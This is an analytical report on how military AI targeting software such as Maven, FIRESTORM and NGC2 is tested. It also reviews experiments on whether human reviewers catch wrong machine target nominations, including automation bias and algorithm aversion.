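On a range, the testers know what every object is because they put it there, so they can score the munition accurately. A hit on the right vehicle is evidence that its sensors, software and steering worked together. But the testers also decide how many vehicles the munition will encounter and what they look like. If they use ten civilian lorries, they will probably never discover that the software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000, they would have to test the software on about 3,000 different lorries without a mistake. They would also have to vary the weather, the light and the angle of approach, and cover some of the lorries with nets.

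Safety staff clear everyone from the range before a live firing, so the operator never faces the situation that most calls for an abort, a person coming into view. Testers can imitate it by moving dummies into view or by ordering aborts when the operator doesn't expect them, and they can jam the link at the same time. Such trials would reveal more than another direct hit, but none appear in the published accounts of the LRPM firings.

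Cost is one limit on live trials. After the last Golden Horde test, General Arnold Bunch, who led the command responsible for Air Force weapons development, said that live testing "becomes costly", according to Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions* (2021). The Air Force did not turn the Golden Horde bombs into a regular weapons programme. It dropped plans for a cooperating decoy and moved the work into a virtual test environment called the Colosseum. A simulator can present a seeker with 3,000 lorries in an afternoon, but they will all be lorries its programmers thought of. Real flights are still needed to show whether the seeker reacts the same way to real lorries.

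## Trials of software that links sensors to launchers

Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-known American software for finding targets and passing them to launchers. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video because its drones recorded more than analysts could watch. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users doubled between January and September 2026.

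Armed forces that test software linking sensors to launchers nearly always measure how fast it works. They count its mistakes less often, and they rarely publish how long a person spent judging each target.

### From a sensor report to a launcher

The software first merges reports from different sensors. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Suppose a satellite reports a long vehicle in the wooded valley at noon, and a drone reports one 3 kilometres away at ten past. A vehicle doing 30 kilometres an hour could have covered that distance, so there may be one launcher or two. If the software wrongly merges the reports, the staff may lose track of a launcher. The software can also count one satellite image twice if two systems pass it on, and the staff may then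 think they have two independent sightings.

The software then detects and labels objects. On Maven's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses algorithms that search satellite images for mobile missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Their detections appear live on the whole staff's screens, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, so an officer may see one before an analyst has checked it.

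When a user selects a detection, Maven lists the weapons and aircraft that could attack it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Once the user chooses one, the order can go out from the same screen. In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, a program searched satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

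| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Merge reports | Puts sensor reports on one map | Question reports that don't fit together |
| Detect and label | Marks possible targets | **Confirm or reject the identification** |
| Propose and rank | Lists possible targets in order | **Check each against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list** |
| Pair with a weapon | Recommends a weapon | Choose the weapon and estimate harm to civilians |
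| Check for friendly forces and aircraft | Warns of conflicts that appear in its data | Clear the area and the flight path |
| Seek approval | Displays the case for the attack | **Approve or refuse the attack** |
| Send the mission | Passes the order to the launcher | **Give the firing command** |

Under American doctrine, a strike cannot proceed past the steps in bold without a person. The software could perform the other steps alone, and there it only informs the people who decide. But if it misses a launcher, no box appears, and an analyst who works from the boxes may never look there. An officer with time to examine 20 targets will probably take the first 20 on the list, so the ranking largely determines which targets anyone examines.

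Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Each transfer took time and risked a mistyped coordinate, but it also gave another person a chance to notice a misidentified target, such as a crane mistaken for a launcher.

### What language models and agents add

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let an analyst ask questions about the data in ordinary English, such as which vehicles have returned to a valley this week. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude for this work. An unnamed official at the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats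 both figures without describing how anyone measured them.

Some intelligence may now reach commanders without a person having checked it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the mapping agency, said in March 2026 that Maven would begin sending out "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. "No human hands" would take part in producing or distributing those reports, according to an article that SoylentNews reposted. A general who approves a strike might be the first person to judge the evidence, even though she would expect an analyst to have done so already.

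An AI agent is a program that works through a task in several steps, usually with a language model choosing each step. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building it with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents will not "autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* says they will start with decision-making and "predictive targeting". Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* reports that the Pentagon aims to build them into systems such as Maven.

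With earlier software, an analyst usually began by selecting a detection or asking a question. An agent can start by itself and give the officer a finished proposal. This is close to the future described in the April 2026 targeting doctrine, in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The officer still has to approve the proposal, but may not know which other possibilities the agent discarded.

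The Pentagon's announcement includes no test results. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports several doubts about the tools. The software executive Vishal Sikka argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word or word fragment, so it must make things up when a task needs more. This objection is weak against an agent that can hand the calculation to an ordinary program. A more practical problem is that many offices are building their own agents. A Pentagon security official said that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

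### Twenty minutes to twenty seconds

In 2020 the Army began a series of trials called Project Convergence. On 23 September that year it showed visitors several live firings at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In the first, satellites photographed the range and sent the pictures to a ground station in Washington state, where a program called Prometheus searched them for targets. Another program, FIRESTORM, compared the available weapons and recommended a cannon 40 kilometres from the target. It also kept two weapons from firing at the same target, a check that operators would otherwise have had to make by telephone. The operators approved the recommendation, and the cannon fired.

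Army officials said that such software had cut the time from sensor to weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, but they did not all time the same thing:

- C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the time from collecting the sensor data to ordering a weapon to attack, and notes that it depended on the quality of the network.
- General Mike Murray, who ran Army Futures Command, counted from the detection of a target until the artillery opened fire, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*.
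- The U.S. Army gave 32 seconds in an article of its own, for the time FIRESTORM took to return information to soldiers.

At a range of 40 kilometres, the operators reportedly sent the order in less time than the shell took to arrive. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees would take about 90 seconds to travel that far, so the report is consistent with any of these figures.

Even the slowest of these times would be useful, because a lorry doing 30 kilometres an hour travels 10 kilometres in 20 minutes but only about 170 metres in 20 seconds. However, the 20 minutes was a general figure for older methods, and neither C4ISRNET nor the Army describes testing those methods against the same targets at Yuma.

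The Army did not publish an error count either. Roque, who watched the firings, reports "multiple misfires" in *Lessons learned* and says people there questioned whether the network was to blame. An official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus was still becoming more accurate, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. This check is sensible, but it takes longer than 20 seconds if the drone isn't already overhead.

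Brigadier General Ross Coffman told reporters that after the software had located a target, "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target." That answer is easy on a range where every target is there for practice. The operators didn't have to find out who was in a farmhouse or ask a lawyer whether the expected harm was excessive. In a war the staff would also have to do this, so the 20 seconds measures how fast the messages travelled, not how fast anyone can responsibly approve a strike.

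### Twenty people and two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven further in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Software companies revised the program in 90-day cycles, and soldiers then used it to find, choose and fire at practice targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell was widely considered the most efficient in American military history.

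If this is accurate, each person did the work of 100. Probasco doesn't define "performance" in this comparison, but it probably means the number of targets a cell handles in a given time. The older cell worked in a war, among civilians and against an enemy who was trying to hide, while the corps was in an exercise. To study how the corps built the software, Probasco interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and watched one development session in June 2023. She notes that details of how the software works were not suitable for publication. Her study is good evidence that the software removed a lot of clerical work, but much weaker evidence that 20 people chose targets as well as 2,000 had.

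In tests made public in early 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts, and it did worse in landscapes unlike the deserts that dominated its training images. The software has changed much since then, so these figures may not apply to the current version. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. They noticed the problem because they knew what the algorithm should have found, but a staff in its first week in a new country may not know this and could miss a similar decline.

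Army leaders hoped that the software would let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions not to attack. If the 20 people in the cell divided these decisions among themselves, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each one.

### People against software in Las Vegas

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments called DASH, in which software companies quickly built planning tools and the organisers compared the results with military staff's work. Unlike the Army at Yuma, the Air Force assessed whether the plans would work. After the first experiment, it said that software had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. The table shows the main results of the other two experiments.

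| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Choose aircraft and weapons for given targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | Plan operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes; 48 per cent of plans viable | Under a minute; 97 per cent viable for the best tool |

The software in DASH-2 produced each plan about 400 times faster than people did, but some of its plans would have failed. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said its mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Such a plan looks reasonable, so only someone who knows the sensor is likely to reject it.

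The Air Force's account is more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, writes that the software was about as accurate as people, and that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true if people also made many mistakes. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Of 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be faulty at 70 per cent validity and 600 at 90 per cent. An officer would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000 at ten seconds each, so in practice the software would also have to choose which few to show.

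The figures for DASH-3, from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), compare the best of several tools with people in general. The Air Force did not publish a rate for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described several other differences to Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages to read beforehand, which the people, unlike the software, partly forgot. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing in a form its program could use.

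These conditions exaggerate the advantage of software over an experienced staff doing familiar work. But wars are also stressful and unfamiliar, and staffs forget what they have read, so the design doesn't fully explain the result. A real headquarters would need somebody to prepare its data as carefully as that company did, while the data kept changing. Generating plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit could carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

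DASH-2 also compared people working alone with people using the software, which is closer to how a headquarters would work. The results released by the Air Force don't include how many of the software's faulty plans its users caught. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH-3, said that some of the output was about 80 per cent of a solution and that this had increased her trust in the system, which is reasonable if she then fixed the rest.

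### A new network for the whole Army

The Army's current effort, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is larger than any of these trials. It is meant to replace separate programs for artillery, supplies, airspace and other work with shared data and a common set of applications. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado has been testing a version led by Anduril since September 2025.

In the first test, crews of M777 howitzers used NGC2's artillery program in place of one that dates from the 1990s. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that a gun was ready to fire before its crew had finished digging it in, according to Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025). In the maker's account, published by Soldier Systems, crews were "digitally ready" in under 30 seconds. With the old program they often had to fix connection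 problems first, but the account doesn't specify how long that took. This is probably a real improvement that raises few difficult questions, because soldiers had spent the saved time fixing connections rather than judging targets.

A trial earlier in 2025 was closer to a controlled comparison. An armoured battalion fought a mock enemy with NGC2 and then with its old communications. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian said the battalion had a "decisive advantage" with the new system and rough parity without it. Using the same battalion both times was a good idea, but he gave no figures. Soldiers who had prepared to fight with one system may also do badly when they suddenly lose it.

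The division's later tests covered more of the targeting chain. In the second, AI models detected a target, soldiers reviewed it and decided to strike, and the same models then compared before-and-after images to verify the hit, according to COTS Journal. Using the same models for both steps could hide a mistake, because if they label a timber lorry as a missile launcher, they may later report a destroyed launcher. A person or a different sensor would be a better check. In the fourth test, soldiers fired a howitzer at a target using Marine Corps data, something the services have found "shockingly difficult" in the past, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

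In May 2026 the division held a larger exercise, Ivy Mass, in which a team playing the enemy attacked the network with jamming and hacking. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) lists shortening the average time from sensor to decision as one aim but reports no result. A further trial followed in July at Fort Irwin, where soldiers also tried the uncrewed DeepFires launcher that month. Afterwards, the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to other units and had been shown to increase the number of targets that soldiers can attack in less time, but it gave no number, baseline or error rate.

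Reporting from Fort Irwin was more mixed. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of connection problems, and that others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Ellis called the system "ready but not done", and DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that the Army may drop some parts of it.

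### The 2025 security memo

In September 2025, the month of the first howitzer test, Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli wrote an internal memo on NGC2's security. *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reports that the memo described "fundamental security" problems, including that the Army could not control which users saw what. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access.

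According to The Sunday Guardian, Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. In October 2025 the general in charge of the programme said the Army had already reduced the risks to an acceptable level. By July 2026, according to Axios, the Army was scanning each application before admitting it, and monitoring tools had automatically isolated one that behaved oddly. These are the right kinds of measures, and a prototype is the best place to find such faults. But the public evidence that these measures worked comes from the people responsible for the system, and the Army has not released a later assessment to compare with the memo.

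A breach is more dangerous when the same network reaches the launchers. An intruder who can read the network learns where friendly troops are, and one who can alter it could change a target's coordinates before the general sees them. She would then approve the attack in good faith, and the launcher would accept the order because its signature was genuine.

The Army is expanding NGC2 anyway. In October 2026 it awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million for new applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army needs better information on the schedule and cost.

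### More time to judge, or more to judge

Supporters of targeting software argue that it takes over the drudgery and leaves people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If a target used to take an analyst 100 minutes and software now does the first 97, the analyst's commander can choose whether the analyst spends the full 100 minutes judging that target or three minutes on each of 33 targets.

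The second choice quickly uses up the time. Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift, for a total of 7,200 minutes a day. If they receive 1,000 nominations a day, they have 7.2 minutes for each nomination. If software quadruples the nominations to 4,000, they have 1.8 minutes. A thousand a day is plausible, since US forces struck more targets than that in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS. Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. If it did so all day, the ten reviewers would have 18 seconds for each.

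These are upper limits, because they assume that reviewers never stop to eat, confer or wait for a page to load. If two people have to check every nomination independently, the times halve to 3.6 minutes and 54 seconds. Some cases also need more time than the average. Suppose that one nomination in ten needs half an hour because people live nearby. With 1,000 nominations, the difficult ones take 3,000 minutes and the other 900 still get 4.7 minutes each. With 4,000, the difficult ones alone would take 12,000 minutes, more than the reviewers have. They would have to rush those cases, set them aside or let software separate them from the easy ones, and a sorting error could mean that a strike near a clinic gets only a quick review.

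The headquarters could keep the 7.2 minutes by employing 40 reviewers, capping the number of nominations, or having software do part of the checking. According to NDTV, some targeting specialists hope for automated comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anything odd for a person to examine. This use of AI could catch the clinic that nobody had entered on the no-strike list, and would add to the reasons for refusing an attack.

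The stated goals, however, are mostly to handle more cases. The 18th Airborne Corps aimed for 1,000 decisions an hour with a small cell, and the Army praises NGC2 for the number of targets that soldiers can attack. The new targeting doctrine also says AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". Commanders have good reason to want this, since an enemy missile launcher that survives because a reviewer was busy may kill people on their own side. But if an army uses the time it saves to attack more targets, it can't also count that time as available for judgment.

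The supply of the most expensive long-range missiles may limit how many targets an army attacks with them. A Dark Eagle battery has at most eight missiles, so its commander gains little from 4,000 target nominations and has good reason to examine the best few closely. Cheap drones weaken this limit, because an army with thousands of them could attack most of the targets its software proposes.

Without firing anything, the Army could test how the number of nominations affects reviewers' judgment. It could give the same reviewers 1,000 nominations on one day and 4,000 on another, include some it knew to be wrong, and count how many of those they approved. It should also vary how often the software is right, because automation bias may get worse when reviewers expect correct answers.

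## Experiments on how people judge machine recommendations

Human review of a machine's proposals is a real check only if the reviewer rejects wrong proposals more often than right ones. An officer who approves everything slows the process without removing any mistakes. One who rejects a third of the proposals at random loses a third of the real targets, and the share of mistakes among the remaining proposals stays the same.

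Researchers test how people judge machine advice by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Some experiments show strong automation bias, while others show the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it came from a machine.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online control a simulated armed drone. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with the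 answer at random, though participants were not told this. The participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Nearly everyone kept their answer when it agreed. In the laboratory, first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

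The participants had good reason to listen to a competent adviser, because they had seen each picture for less than a second and rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, although it had told them it could be wrong and nobody had shown them its record. The online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves. They were also somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the bias was weaker when following the robot could lead to a killing.

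This experiment didn't compare the robot with a human, so the result doesn't show that people trust machines more than colleagues. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by asking 295 online volunteers to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones, with advice that was wrong half the time. Volunteers matched the wrong advice on 17.9 of 40 faces if they thought it came from AI and 16.7 of 40 if they thought it came from people, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a readiness to take advice from anyone. Volunteers who said they always used the advice were 8 percentage points less accurate than those who said they ignored it.

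### Friend or enemy in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They could change their answer after seeing the advice, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

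People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after advice from an algorithm. Their chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those who knew least and 16 per cent for those with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. The differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants also had little to lose by taking advice, because they could hardly tell the aircraft apart. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would give 2.5.

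Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after statistical adjustment for differences in skill and background.

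The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made hardly any difference. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain these results, but they can't prove it, because the cadets had also chosen a military career, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public did.

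The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a much more common mistake than overtrust, but that figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of those rounds, or about 519, had an AI adviser. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with a cadet who was already right, and to record the cadet's unchanged answer as a rejection.

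### Soldiers who trusted the machine too little

The largest experiment with military personnel found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting program and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the information behind the recommendation.

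In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also warns that the study he discusses is a single one with clear limitations. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) wondered whether the participants had been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching.

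The result is also hard to use for judging human review, because the experiment compared how readily people approved strikes proposed by software and by officers, and a lower approval rate does not mean better judgment. A reviewer who is suspicious of everything the software proposes will reject good nominations along with bad ones. Likewise, when more detail leads people to approve as many of the software's strikes as the officers', they may have understood the evidence better or merely felt reassured.

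In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore AI labels when deciding whether to shoot. The 81 trainees acted as gunners with a remote-controlled weapon and watched 20-second clips in which a person produced a gun or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels had no statistically significant effect, even after the researchers blurred the film for a second group.

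The blurred clips are closer to what a drone camera shows in bad weather, but only 27 people watched them. That gives roughly 50 decisions for each kind of label in each series of clips, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. Participants also said that the clips felt slow and that the enemy was obvious, so they had little need of a label. An analyst looking at a long vehicle under a camouflage net can't identify it as easily and has more need of one.

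People in another study objected to machine advice on principle. *Robots in the moral loop* compares how participants responded to advice from a robot and from a human on ethical decisions in a military setting. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. But people don't always notice what has influenced them, so their written comments are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers.

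### What makes people defer

People's uncertainty about their own judgement has the clearest effect. In the laboratory, Holbrook's participants had an average confidence of 66 out of 100 in the answers they kept despite the robot's disagreement and 49 in those they reversed. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the software is good at the cases people find hard. If cloud or camouflage makes both the reviewer and the software less accurate, the reviewer will defer just when the software is most likely to be wrong.

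A machine's past performance also affects how people judge its recommendations, and can lead them to trust it too much or too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82 to 46 per cent. This result is more worrying for a targeting staff than the one with the robot, because the radiologists were trained people doing their own job.

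Many of the Australian trainees, by contrast, said they stopped trusting the labels after they noticed the first mistake. Reviewers may thus stop checking nominations because the software is nearly always right, or ignore them because of one early mistake, regardless of whether the next nomination is right.

A developer's assurance can have a similar effect. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, particularly if they already trusted AI. The description had no connection with the quality of the advice. A commander who tells the staff that the software is "battle-proven" may raise their trust in the same way, even if it was proven in a desert and they are fighting in a forest.

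There is less evidence on time pressure and workload than the public debate suggests. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. Their participants judged ten aircraft each, and Holbrook's judged 12 pictures, so neither study shows how well an officer examines a target nomination after hundreds of others in the same shift.

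In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their detection when they were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the software did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A headquarters that relies on reviewers to report when they are unsure might therefore hear fewer doubts about the wrong targets.

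### An illustration with 10,000 objects

The following numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer's ability to reject false nominations matters so much.

Suppose that software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers and 9,900 are harmless. It nominates 95 per cent of the launchers as targets, but also 2 per cent of the harmless objects. That gives 95 correct nominations and 198 false ones. About two-thirds of the nominations are wrong, despite the low error rate, because there are so many more harmless objects than launchers.

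A good reviewer passes 95 per cent of the true nominations and rejects 80 per cent of the false ones. About 90 launchers and 40 harmless objects remain. If the same reviewer rejects only half of the false nominations, perhaps because of automation bias, 99 harmless objects remain and more than half of the approved attacks would hit the wrong thing. In general:

false approvals ÷ true approvals = (false nominations ÷ true nominations) × (share of false ones passed ÷ share of true ones passed)

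For the good reviewer, this is (198 ÷ 95) × (0.20 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.44 false approvals for every true one.

| Review | Real targets approved | Harmless objects approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| One reviewer, who rejects half of the false nominations | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| One reviewer, who rejects 80% of them | 90 | 40 | 30% |
| One distrustful reviewer, who rejects 90% of them but also half of the true ones | 48 | 20 | 29% |
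| Two independent reviewers, who each reject 80% | 86 | 8 | 8% |
| Two reviewers, when half of the first one's mistakes also fool the second | 86 | 24 | 22% |

The distrustful reviewer approves half as many wrong attacks as the good one, but also only about half as many right ones. The list is no more reliable, because distrust has not made the reviewer better at telling a launcher from a lorry. Twenty harmless vehicles and the people in them are spared, but 52 launchers survive and can still fire. Some commanders would accept that trade-off and others would not.

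A second reviewer who is as good as the first cuts the wrong approvals from 40 to eight and wrongly rejects only four or five more launchers, provided the two make their mistakes independently. They may not if, for example, half of the 40 wrongly approved objects are mobile cranes that look exactly like launchers in the satellite image. If both reviewers see only that image, the second will pass all 20 cranes and four of the other 20 objects, so 24 wrong approvals remain. A drone picture from the side might expose the cranes, so giving the second reviewer different evidence matters more than choosing someone of higher rank.

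Rejection rates of 50 and 80 per cent are plausible. When given wrong advice, the very experienced radiologists gave the right answer 46 per cent of the time. Pearson's volunteers resisted wrong advice for 57 per cent of the faces, and the cadets resisted it in about 92 per cent of the easier trials. The tasks differ too much to show which figure would apply to a targeting staff.

### Remedies in the interface and in training

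Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer is not enough to prevent overtrust if they can quietly change their decision afterward. In the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants answered before the robot spoke, but still reversed most of the answers it disputed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice arrives, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals.

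It would be more useful to keep the analyst's first answer and send every disagreement to another person, who doesn't know which view came from the software. This takes extra time only when the analyst and the software disagree. It also requires the analyst to see the image without the software's markings, which is hard to arrange in a system such as Maven, because its yellow boxes are often why the analyst is looking at that spot. A headquarters could still hide the boxes and have a second analyst label the same picture, mixed in with pictures in which the software found nothing.

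Warning people that an AI can make mistakes gives them only limited protection from its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants sorted pictures by the proportion of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one kind of picture. People without advice got 4 per cent of those pictures wrong. With the advice, the error rate was 35 per cent for people who had not been warned and 32 per cent for those who had. The warning had a larger effect in a second phase, where the error rate was 24 per cent without it and 15 per cent with it. It seems to have limited how much of the AI's error people adopted as their own, but it barely protected them while they could see the AI's advice.

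Explanations can make people trust software more without helping them judge it. In the Israeli experiment, the additional detail removed the aversion to the software, and evaluations were reportedly more thoughtful. A review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review favours designs that make people verify the output for themselves. For a suspected launcher, an explanation such as "long vehicle with launch rails, 94 per cent confidence" gives the reviewer little to verify. The software could instead show the original image, its age, the second-best label and whether another sensor agrees.

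Training should include the software's failures in the places where the army expects to use it. Trainees need to see it mistake a crane for a launcher, but also find a launcher they missed, so that one error doesn't make them ignore it. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction could even be harmful if it leaves people at the overconfident stage. Among participants who had done badly when practising, good use of the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. However, the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

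### From one decision to a headquarters

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, and their decisions could not kill anyone. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, as the Israeli participants were when civilians were at risk, but might also make her more afraid of missing a launcher that then fires at her own troops. Experiments with senior officers have mostly measured opinions. For example, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, which differ greatly from judging a picture of a vehicle.

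Participants in the experiments also learn little about what their organisation wants, whereas a headquarters constantly shows its staff what it wants through its procedures and what its commanders praise. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the leadership, even when every operator is unbiased. Horowitz and Kahn see something similar in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, where established practice favoured the automatic settings.

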